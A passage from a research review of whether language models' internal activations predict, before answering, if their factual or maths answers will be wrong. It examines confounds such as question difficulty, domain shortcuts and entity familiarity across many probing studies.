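On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864, and its values were close to the actual success rates. The same model, trained only on trivia, scored 0.928 on simple arithmetic but 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K (school maths word problems) and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a story passage. Training on the other tasks as well raised the GSM8K score to 0.752.

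P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall came before the question. On maths problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones, and hints written for a different problem lowered it. So a longer prompt was not enough to raise P(IK). Kossen and colleagues did not rule out prompt length as an explanation in their experiment with added passages.

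Kadavath and colleagues warn that P(IK) might still measure how hard a question is in general. P(IK) can also be high for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number at random.

To separate difficulty from knowledge, researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text. On the TriviaQA test set, 650 questions were answered correctly only by A and another 826 only by B. A's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions that only it got right, which general difficulty cannot explain.

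Most of the predictive power did not depend on whether a model was predicting its own successes or another model's. Models A and B both reached an AUROC of 0.863 when trained to predict A's successes. When trained to predict B's successes, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846.

### The in-advance correctness direction

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a similar signal without changing the model. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each TriviaQA question they stored the hidden state at the last prompt token and checked whether the model's answer was right. They then averaged the hidden states for right answers (μ_true) and for wrong ones (μ_false), and took the difference:

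w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They call w the in-advance correctness direction. A positive score means that the hidden state lies on the side of the right answers. They chose the layer for each model on a separate set of 10,000 trivia questions, and the best one was usually in the middle of the model or later. As few as 160 questions were enough for a fairly good direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of about 48,500.

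For comparison, they trained classifiers, which they call assessors, to predict the same model's errors from a vector that an OpenAI embedding model computes from the question's text. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. These are AUROCs averaged over the six models, with the direction and the assessor (a logistic regression) trained only on TriviaQA:

| Test questions | Correctness direction | Question text alone | Stated confidence |
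|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, predictions from the question's text alone were as good as those from the direction. A more flexible assessor built from decision trees beat the direction in all six models, by 3 to 11 points. But on new kinds of factual question, the direction was usually much better. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transferable signal that is absent from the text.

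The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because the methods differ in more than their input. A trained classifier can adapt to the peculiarities of TriviaQA much more than a difference of two averages can. The tree-based assessor did better than the logistic regression on trivia but worse on birth years and cities in every model, as we would expect if flexibility were part of the problem. A fairer test would have used the same difference of averages on the text vectors.

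A signal for the form of the question can't explain the results on cities and birth years. Every question in the cities set asks which country a city is in, and every question in the people set asks for a year of birth, so such a signal could not separate right answers from wrong ones within either set. A signal for entity familiarity could, since mainly the names vary.

Individual examples also fit the idea that the scores reflect familiarity. Among the questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, while those about the actors Jim Carter and David Keith had some of the lowest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was about A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882.

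Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for a specific answer. The questions they declined had lower scores than those they got wrong, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction measures confidence. But the researchers had counted these replies as wrong answers in training, so the direction may partly separate refusals from attempts. Low familiarity would also produce this pattern, since the Gemma and Claude models discussed earlier tend to decline questions about names they do not recognise.

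### Why maths problems are different

The direction's failure on GSM8K is similar to the weak transfer of P(IK). The models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, and the direction, which was learned from trivia, scored between 0.50 and 0.60. It worked on sums such as 5 plus 2, which a model can answer at once. The outcome of a word problem depends on several steps that the model has not yet taken when the probe is applied.

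Long reasoning seems to make prediction harder for linear probes. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a non-linear one. The non-linear probe therefore picked up information, present before the answer, that a single direction could not capture.

Hidden states can also contain a good estimate of how hard people find a problem. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), linear probes predicted human difficulty ratings for competition maths problems with a correlation of up to 0.88. A probe could predict errors from that estimate, and this may have happened with Di Cicco's programming tasks.

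### Three shortcuts in the data

Seo and colleagues set out to measure how much of a probe's success comes from information that anyone could get from the question. They describe several shortcuts that this information makes possible.

The domain, or subject, of a question can help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions about capitals right and 10% of questions about people's professions, and a test set has equal numbers of both. A probe that detected only the domain would reach an AUROC of 0.90, though it could not distinguish between any two questions about capitals. ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts in 31 domains, is similar to this example, because Llama 3 8B was right nearly always or nearly never in many of the domains.

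The type of question is another shortcut, as with the yes-no questions in BioASQ. On Mintaka, a set of factual questions of mixed types, Llama 3 8B got 73% of the yes-no questions right but only 40% of those with numerical answers.

Incomplete answer keys can let a probe predict from the question alone which answers will be marked wrong. One ParaRel question asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If this happens often, a probe can learn to predict an error whenever a question asks for someone's field, and its prediction will match the label even when the model's answer is correct.

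### Predicting errors with a small text encoder

Since nobody can list every shortcut, Seo and colleagues try to measure their combined effect. They give the question to sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which turns it into a vector. A classifier then learns to predict from this vector whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The encoder has no access to Llama and is too small to hold many facts, so they treat the classifier's AUROC as the part that comes from the question. They call it the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. The rest is what they attribute to the model's awareness of its own knowledge:

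model's share ≈ AUROC(hidden-state probe) − AQE

They calculated this for ParaRel in two ways. First they trained and tested the classifiers on questions from the same 15 domains. Then they tested them on the other 16 domains, where knowing which of the training domains were hard was no longer directly useful. The figures are AUROCs:

| Model and test domains | Text encoder (AQE) | Hidden-state probe | Difference |
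|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, same domains | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| Llama 3 8B, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3 70B, same domains | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3 70B, new domains | 0.533 | 0.687 | 0.154 |

For the 8B model in familiar domains, the probe, which reads the hidden states, scores only 6 points higher than the encoder, which sees only the question. A researcher who saw only the probe's score of 0.888 might easily take it for strong evidence of self-knowledge. In new domains, the encoder falls almost to chance and the probe loses 18 points, so the probe must also have relied heavily on the domain. It still scores 13 points higher than the encoder there.

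The lead varies between data sets. It was 11 points on Mintaka after Seo and colleagues removed the yes-no and numerical questions and separated the domains. It was 18 points on HotpotQA without its comparison questions, which offer two choices or ask for a yes or no, and 7 points for longer explanations of a named entity in new domains.

Seo and colleagues also tested a much simpler predictor. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this average scored 0.692 in the familiar domains, far below the probe's 0.888, but 0.731 in the new ones, slightly above the probe's 0.703. They argue that a single number can hold little information about the question, so it must mostly describe the model. That seems too strong, because a question with few plausible answers can also concentrate the probability on a few tokens. But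 the probe's thousands of inputs gave it no advantage in the new domains.

### Can we subtract one AUROC from another?

The calculation assumes that the contributions of the question and the model can be added. AUROCs generally do not add, partly because they cannot exceed 1. The question alone gives 0.826, so a second signal can raise the AUROC by at most 0.174, however strong it is.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the two signals are independent and that each has bell-shaped scores of equal width for right and wrong answers. We can then convert each AUROC into a distance z on the standard bell curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. If a probe combines the signals in the best way,

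z² = z_question² + z_model²

This calculation gives the 8B model's signal alone an AUROC of about 0.78 in familiar domains and about 0.69 in the new ones. The model's share therefore appears to shrink when the domains change, whereas subtraction makes it appear to double.

The 6 and 13 points measure how much the hidden states add once the text encoder's information is already available. The example shows that they are not amounts of self-knowledge. Nor are 0.78 and 0.69 better estimates of it, because the real signals surely overlap. The two ParaRel tests also use different questions, so the increase from 6 to 13 points may not come only from removing the domain shortcut.

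The encoder's vector for a question may also reflect how famous the entity is, as well as the kind of question, because text encoders learn from large collections of text in which famous names are common. Popularity often predicts whether a model will be right. If sBERT detects popularity, the subtraction removes part of the entity familiarity in the hidden states and counts it as a property of the question.

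The experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues make this concern plausible. Their text-based assessor scored 0.66 on birth years and 0.68 on cities, where every question has the same form. Most of that performance must have come from the names, or from short descriptions such as "politician from South Africa". sBERT is a much smaller encoder, and its score of 0.576 on new ParaRel domains suggests that it learned little about fame that carried over, though nobody has shown that its vectors contain no information about fame.

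The subtraction could also overestimate the target model's self-knowledge. A small encoder can miss signs of difficulty that a larger model would detect, such as an obscure technical term. Information that any capable reader could get from the question would then count as self-knowledge.

### Using another language model for comparison

A larger model is a stricter comparison because it can extract more information from the question. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict from MMLU questions alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate, which makes these two figures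 weak evidence about self-knowledge.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained linear probes on each model's hidden states to predict which questions each of the three would answer correctly, and compared the probes by AUROC. On full test sets, probes on a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. For Llama and Qwen, both kinds of probe did about equally well on factual questions.

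However, any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe on Gemma could therefore predict Llama's success by detecting what Gemma knows. Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

There, each model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the competing probes did on all three sets of factual questions. With the larger Qwen 3 32B added to the comparison, the three original models' hidden states beat the best competing probe by only 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers, and not every difference was significant. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, which fits the idea that it depends on facts the model has recalled. The models' own hidden states had no advantage on maths, and the competing probes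 did better at most layers on one set of word problems.

This test makes the competing probe look worse than it would on ordinary questions, so the size of the lead is harder to interpret. If the probe relies on whether Gemma can answer a question, it will tend to be wrong where Gemma and Llama differ. But that could only happen if Gemma's hidden states contain information about Gemma's own success, so the result is still evidence that model-specific information exists.

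Model-specific information may reflect familiarity with an entity rather than confidence in an answer. If Llama saw an obscure painter's name often in training and Gemma saw it rarely, their familiarity with the painter would differ, and their answers might too. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to names and other nouns, the probes kept much of their predictive power on factual questions. The researchers attribute this to familiarity with the concepts involved. Entity familiarity counts as public information when it comes from fame that affects all models alike, and as private when it comes from one model's unusual exposure to a name.

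### Comparing two answers to the same question

The simplest way to control for a question's difficulty is to compare attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with synthetic logic questions and a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. Its probe used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

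Across different questions, simple facts about the question and the probabilities of the generated tokens predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. But when one attempt at a question was right and another was wrong, the hidden-state probe gave the right one the higher score 74% of the time. Question difficulty cannot explain this, because both attempts were at the same question. However, the result comes from only 73 pairs, and a language model trained to predict success from the visible text did about as well, so the signal was also available in the text.

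This design only works once the attempts have begun to differ, so it cannot test a probe at the pre-answer position.

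## Does the signal tell right answers from wrong ones about familiar entities?

A signal for entity familiarity should predict errors about obscure people much better than errors about famous ones. Researchers can therefore learn what a probe responds to by testing it on errors about entities the model recognises.

### Errors driven by the entity and errors detached from it

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sort a model's errors by how much the answer depends on the person named in the question. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they treat as correct, although Obama taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere. The same association can lead it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city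 of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may give Portland as her birthplace, a guess that depends little on her name.

The Obama sentences are only an illustration. The data are 12,293 prompts about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata, such as "The name of the father of [person] is".

Cheang and colleagues first let the model answer with its most probable tokens. If the answer is wrong, they run the prompt again while blocking attention to the person's name, and measure how much the probabilities of the next token change. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the original distribution P and the new one Q with their average M:

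JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and at most ln 2, about 0.69. With only two possible completions, the divergence is about 0.007 if the probability of "Chicago" drops from 0.8 to 0.7, and 0.19 if it drops from 0.8 to 0.2.

The threshold is the average divergence among the model's correct answers. Errors above it are "associated hallucinations", or entity-driven errors, and the rest are "unassociated hallucinations", or detached errors. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 entity-driven and 7,381 detached errors, while Mistral 7B gave 3,354 correct answers and made 1,284 entity-driven and 7,655 detached errors. About one error in six was entity-driven for Llama and one in seven for Mistral. But the threshold is strict, because an error has to depend on the name more than the average correct answer does. Many correct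 answers would presumably fall below it, and some detached errors may involve a fair amount of recall.

The mix of errors changes with fame. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were entity-driven errors and 94% were detached errors. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 14% were entity-driven errors and 34% were detached errors.

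Entity-driven errors therefore made up about 1% of errors about the least popular people and 29% about the most popular. But most errors were detached even for popular people. Llama may easily recognise an actor without having learned the name of the actor's mother, and then it has to guess.

### Detecting the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. They used 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers for training and 200 of each for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. They also tried the probability of the answer, page views, and the agreement between five sampled answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

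| Signal | Detached errors | Entity-driven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last prompt token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the hidden state at the last prompt token.

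Page views alone detected detached errors almost as well as the probes did, although they come from Wikipedia's traffic and contain no information about the model's hidden states. A probe that scores 0.91 or 0.93 on such errors may therefore be detecting little more than fame. (The same doubt applies to the "uncertainty" latent in Gemma 2B IT.)

Page views did no better than guessing at separating entity-driven errors from correct answers. The people in these questions were therefore about as popular as those in the questions Llama answered correctly, so the right-hand column is close to a test on familiar entities. The best probe still reached 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the hidden states contained some information about errors beyond page views.

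That information may be about the kind of question rather than a particular answer. In all of these prompts, the type of fact requested comes before the name, so even the hidden state at the name's last token can indicate whether the question is about a father or a birth date. If Llama makes entity-driven errors more often on questions about fathers, a probe could use the kind of question to help predict those errors.

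A test that mixed the two kinds of error would hide most of this difference. If one probe had both of the best scores, its AUROC on Llama's natural mix of errors would be their weighted average, 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89. Training on a mixture also lowered the probes' AUROC for detached errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

Sampling did not solve the problem, probably because a strong association with the name produces the same wrong answer on most tries.

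Training the model to refuse did not separate entity-driven errors from correct answers either. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made detached errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 others that it had got right. On new questions, it then declined 82% of those that had led to detached errors, but only 28% of those that had led to entity-driven errors. That was about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on entity-driven errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

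An entity's popularity can help more when the model has a specific claim to check. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models change one fact in a true sentence, for instance by making a Scottish musician Irish, and then asked the same models whether the sentence contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 22% of these errors when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned step by step. With reasoning, it caught more of the errors about popular entities (a rank correlation of 0.57 across 20 popularity groups). But it had made these errors on request, and they may be easier to catch than its spontaneous mistakes.

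### Does the sorting rule produce the result?

Cheang and colleagues use attention to the name to define the two kinds of error, so their finding that it distinguishes them follows from the definition. They accept this, but point to two other interventions, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the name's tokens and, separately, at the last prompt token. Both changed the model's output strongly for correct answers and entity-driven errors, and much less for detached errors. They regard this as independent confirmation that entity-driven errors and correct answers come from the same recall process.

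The confirmation is only partly independent, because attention carries information out of the hidden states at the name. If blocking attention changes an answer, corrupting those hidden states should usually change it too. The page-view results are better evidence because the sorting rule doesn't use popularity.

The rule probably explains part of the gap between the two columns. Blocking attention to the name has the largest effect when the original distribution is concentrated on one answer and the distribution after blocking is not. The rule therefore tends to select confident errors, and it is unsurprising that the answer's probability cannot detect them. Probes can use the fact that the model has drawn little information from the name to detect other errors, but the rule removes that cue.

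The hidden states show how strong that cue is. At layer 25, those at the last prompt token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 among detached errors, but only about 0.2 among correct answers and among entity-driven errors. When the hidden states carry little information about the person, they stay similar from one question to the next, so a probe can easily recognise them.

However, the sorting rule does not remove other signs of an error. If the hidden state clearly indicated that "Chicago" was false, a probe could have learned to detect this from 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. The low scores for entity-driven errors are therefore a real finding about these probes, even though the rule exaggerates the contrast with detached errors. A better probe may still exist, since the one at the last prompt token used only the final layer.

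Detached errors about popular people would be another useful test. The names are familiar but the model seems not to retrieve the requested fact, so a probe that responded only to familiarity should miss them. Cheang and colleagues don't report separate detection scores for these errors.

### Polish athletes: recognition without reliable facts

Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both recognition and accuracy on the same names. It tested four Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. It used the same request for a one-sentence answer as the later study.

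At the pre-answer position, a linear probe separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly in every model. Two measures that need no training came close. They describe how widely the activity in a feed-forward layer spreads over its neurons. If a_i is the activation of neuron i, its share of the activity is

p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j²

The inverse participation ratio, Σ p_i², is 1 if only one neuron is active and 1/n if n neurons are equally active. The other measure is the entropy of the neurons' shares of the activity, −Σ p_i ln p_i. Activity tended to be spread more widely for unfamiliar names. The better of the two measures separated famous from invented athletes with scores of 0.946 to 0.984, depending on the model.

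Accuracy was much lower and depended heavily on the model's size. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge them, once strictly and once more leniently. The last two columns give the number of athletes, out of 42, for whom all five answers were correct:

| Bielik model | Famous or invented: probe AUROC | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
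| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added something false, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict counts are somewhat too low because they include answers cut off at the 64-token limit and verdicts the software could not read. The lenient judge accepted omissions and cut-off sentences but still counted invented major achievements as errors.

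Recognition looks independent of model size here partly because the test is so easy. With ten bands of popularity, the larger Bielik models did better. But the smallest model's results show that recognising an entity is not enough to answer questions about it correctly, since it did not give five fully correct answers about any of the famous athletes.

Brzezinka found that the Bielik models hardly ever declined to answer, with two refusals and one hedged reply among 2,520 answers. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, although it did not stop Gemma-4 12B from refusing.

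### Right and wrong answers about famous athletes

Brzezinka also tested whether the signals could separate the famous athletes a model got right from those it got wrong. An athlete counted as right if at least three, at least four or all five of the answers passed the lenient judge. With four models, this gives twelve comparisons, of which eight have at least eight athletes in each group:

| Bielik model | Correct answers required | Wrong / right athletes | Better spread measure | Probe |
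|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4 of 5 | 31 / 11 | 0.716 | 0.824 |
| 1.5B | 3 of 5 | 23 / 19 | 0.698 | 0.584 |
| 4.5B | 5 of 5 | 26 / 16 | 0.748 | 0.762 |
| 4.5B | 4 of 5 | 17 / 25 | 0.735 | 0.807 |
| 7B | 5 of 5 | 18 / 24 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| 7B | 4 of 5 | 12 / 30 | 0.703 | 0.897 |
| 7B | 3 of 5 | 8 / 34 | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| 11B | 5 of 5 | 9 / 33 | 0.681 | 0.929 |

Most of these AUROCs are weaker evidence than they look, because each is the best result from dozens of layers. Searching that many layers can produce an apparent signal even with random labels. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels in the comparison of 84 famous and invented athletes, the best layer's AUROC still exceeded 0.70 to 0.74 in one run out of twenty. With only 42 athletes, chance should produce even higher values.

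The results also vary without a clear pattern. For the 7B model, the probe's AUROC is 0.706 when the requirement is five correct answers, 0.897 when it is four, and 0.772 when it is three. For the 1.5B model, the comparison with the most evenly balanced groups gives 0.584.

The highest AUROC, 0.929 for the 11B model, depends on only nine athletes about whom the model made errors. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.11. Brzezinka calls this result suggestive. Even if it holds up, it may reflect differences in familiarity, because some athletes on a list of famous Poles are much better known than others.

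### Semantic entropy for the same athletes

Brzezinka computed semantic entropy from the same five answers, using Claude Sonnet 5 to group them by meaning. The first three columns of figures give the average entropy, and the last two give AUROCs for semantic entropy as a detector:

| Bielik model | Famous | Obscure | Invented | Famous or invented | Right or wrong, all athletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
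| 1.5B | 0.91 | 1.49 | 1.42 | 0.778 | – |
| 4.5B | 0.59 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.759 | 0.776 |
| 7B | 0.67 | 1.47 | 1.06 | 0.711 | 0.829 |
| 11B | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.97 | 0.832 | 0.872 |

The largest model's answers about famous athletes agreed with one another far more than the smallest model's did. In all four models, answers varied more for obscure athletes than for invented ones. Since obscure athletes can hardly be less familiar than invented ones, variation does not simply increase as familiarity decreases.

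Semantic entropy detects errors with an AUROC of up to 0.872 across all 126 athletes, but 84 of them are obscure or invented, and the model will nearly always be wrong about those.

Suppose a score separates famous athletes from the others perfectly but gives every famous athlete the same value. Under the strict judge, the 11B model was right about 19 famous athletes and wrong about 23. If it was also wrong about all 84 others, it made 107 errors. The score would rank the 84 errors about other athletes correctly and tie on the 23 about famous ones, so its AUROC would be (84 + 23/2) / 107, or 0.89. The same calculation gives 0.84 for the 4.5B model and 0.86 for the 7B model. For all three models, a score that measured only fame would have done slightly better than semantic entropy.

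The 0.872 is therefore no evidence that semantic entropy separates right from wrong answers about famous athletes. It also doesn't support Brzezinka's conclusion that semantic entropy detects errors where the spread measures fail, because Brzezinka tested those measures only on the 42 famous athletes.

### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

Many errors about famous people may occur because the model doesn't know the requested fact. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, looked for errors on questions a model can answer. They asked Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each question six times after three worked examples, and counted the answer as known if all six replies were correct.

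They then changed the text in front of the known questions. Llama's answer for Greenland's national animal changed from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. With mild changes like this, the models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. When the prompt began with three wrong answers to other questions, the error rate was 11% to 24%. The mild prompts had only one worked example instead of three, which may explain some of the errors.

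In one experiment, Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hidden states from the last token of the question, with the wrong examples in the prompt. The classifier predicted which known questions the model would get wrong, and they describe its potential as strong. The model could answer all of these questions under the neutral prompt, so the classifier cannot have succeeded just by recognising facts the model had never learned.

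This is some evidence for a pre-answer signal that reflects more than familiarity. But the questions concern different entities, and a model may give up a correct answer more readily when the entity is less familiar. The wrong examples also varied at random between questions, so the classifier may have detected which examples were most misleading.

Models make some errors on known questions with high confidence. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, used a prompt in the voice of a child with a school project. In about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors, the first token of the wrong answer had a probability of at least 0.5. In a fifth of the chat version's errors, that probability was at least 0.9.

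*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with more natural prompts and set the threshold between certain and uncertain answers at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions still counted as certain, depending on the model, the data set and the measure of certainty. With semantic entropy as the measure, the figures for the chat version of Mistral were 23% on TriviaQA and 31% on Natural Questions.

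For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, high-certainty errors recurred on the same questions under different prompts more often than chance would predict. The sets of errors under two prompts overlapped by an average of 18%, measured as the questions in both sets divided by the questions in either, compared with 6% for random sets of errors of the same size. Gemma 2 27B also made high-certainty errors, and its certainty was about the same as the 9B model's or slightly higher.

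Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the models had stored the answers to the questions labelled "known". They steered the models' activations towards the average for correct answers, which adds no outside information. On TriviaQA this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown questions, which suggests that the models had stored answers to more of the known questions.

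In *HACK*, certainty-based methods for declining questions missed many of the confident errors, while linear probes detected these errors almost as well as others. The probe result seems to conflict with the poor results for entity-driven errors in Cheang and colleagues. But most of the probes in *HACK* use the end of the answer, where the wrong answer is already in the text, so they may not work as well at the position before the answer.

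### The same entities in different questions

To rule out familiarity, researchers can keep the entities the same and change the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) does something similar with questions about scientists that make a model choose between two candidates. It also asks directly for the facts that determine the answer, in a separate question about each candidate.

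One Claude configuration answered both direct questions correctly for 76% of the items but still chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those cases. These errors made up 61% of all its wrong choices. The figures imply that it chose wrongly about 40% of the time when it missed at least one direct question, roughly twice the error rate when it answered both correctly. The candidates were the same throughout, so their familiarity cannot explain why the model could state the facts but not use them. These results cover only the model's answers, not its hidden states, so they do not show whether a pre-answer probe could have predicted the wrong choices.

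*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) varies only the wording of the question, and separates errors that disappear with rephrasing from errors that recur under every phrasing. (It calls the recurring errors "confabulations", which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.) It treats knowledge as accessible if any tested condition leads to a correct answer. That is a much weaker requirement than six correct answers out of six, and a lucky guess could meet it.

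The most direct test of a pre-answer probe would use several facts about one person. If a model gets an actor's date of birth right but the father's name wrong, a probe for errors should give the second question a higher score. A signal that measured only familiarity would rank such pairs no better than chance. A probe could also pass by scoring all questions about fathers higher because they are harder, so the test would also need people for whom the model gets the father right and the date wrong.

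## Do semantic entropy probes mostly read familiarity?

A semantic entropy probe is trained on how much a model's answers agree, not on whether they are right. So the main doubt about these probes is that they may rank questions well only because a model's answers usually vary more when the name in the question is unfamiliar to it.

The familiarity hypothesis has two parts. On ordinary factual questions, a score for entity familiarity alone would separate high from low semantic entropy about as well as a probe trained and tested on such questions at the pre-answer position. Among questions about equally familiar entities, that probe would do little better than guessing.

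The main alternative to the familiarity hypothesis is that the probe predicts how much the model's answers to a particular question vary. Its score would then differ between two questions about the same person when the spread of answers differs. A probe could also respond mostly to the kind of question. All three hypotheses are about what the probe uses, and the hidden state may well contain information that the probe ignores.

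### The argument for the hypothesis

The argument is that a probe trained on ordinary questions will rely on familiarity, because familiarity is easy to detect before the model answers and correlates with semantic entropy on those questions.

Linear probes can read an entity's familiarity from a model's activations with high accuracy. Brzezinka trained probes at the pre-answer position to separate famous from invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and they reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 in all four Bielik models. For athletes, the probes were close to their best from about a fifth of the way through the layers. Probes trained on one kind of person also worked on the others, with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.998. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) used linear classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether an entity had occurred in its training data, and they scored above 90% for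 models with more than 2 billion parameters.

However, the wording of the question can interfere with detecting familiarity. Brzezinka's prompts asked "who is" for people and "what is" for cities, and in the 7B model a probe trained on cities scored only 0.637 on athletes. With one neutral wording for both cities and writers, probes trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities. Ordinary question sets contain thousands of wordings, so a single direction may not capture familiarity equally well in all of them.

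Some direct evidence also links familiarity to semantic entropy. In the same study, semantic entropy separated famous from obscure real athletes with an AUROC of 0.83 in the two smaller Bielik models and 0.93 in the two larger ones. Cheang and colleagues offer a mechanism. In Llama 3 8B, the hidden-state vectors at a person's name were up to about 5% shorter before a detached error than before a correct answer. Less information about the person then reached the end of the prompt, and the next-token probabilities were spread over many possible names, rather than concentrated on a few as they were for correct answers and entity-driven errors.

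These measurements come from prompts that name one person and ask who they are, or ask for a relative or a birth date. There seems to be no published measurement of how strongly familiarity and semantic entropy correlate on TriviaQA or the other datasets that Kossen and colleagues used. Many trivia questions describe the thing they ask for without naming it, and others name several things that may differ in how familiar they are to the model. The link between familiarity and semantic entropy also depends on the model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, semantic entropy did not separate real names from invented ones in Gemma-4 12B or Qwen3 14B, although a familiarity probe did.

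That the probe will rely on familiarity is an inference. It is a reasonable one, partly because of how the training works. Kossen and colleagues used logistic regression with the default settings of a common software library, which minimises

½‖w‖² + Σ ln(1 + e^(−y_i (w·h_i + b)))

where y_i is +1 for a question with high entropy and −1 for one with low entropy. The term ½‖w‖² penalises large weights, so the probe can use a signal cheaply if that signal moves the hidden state a long way.

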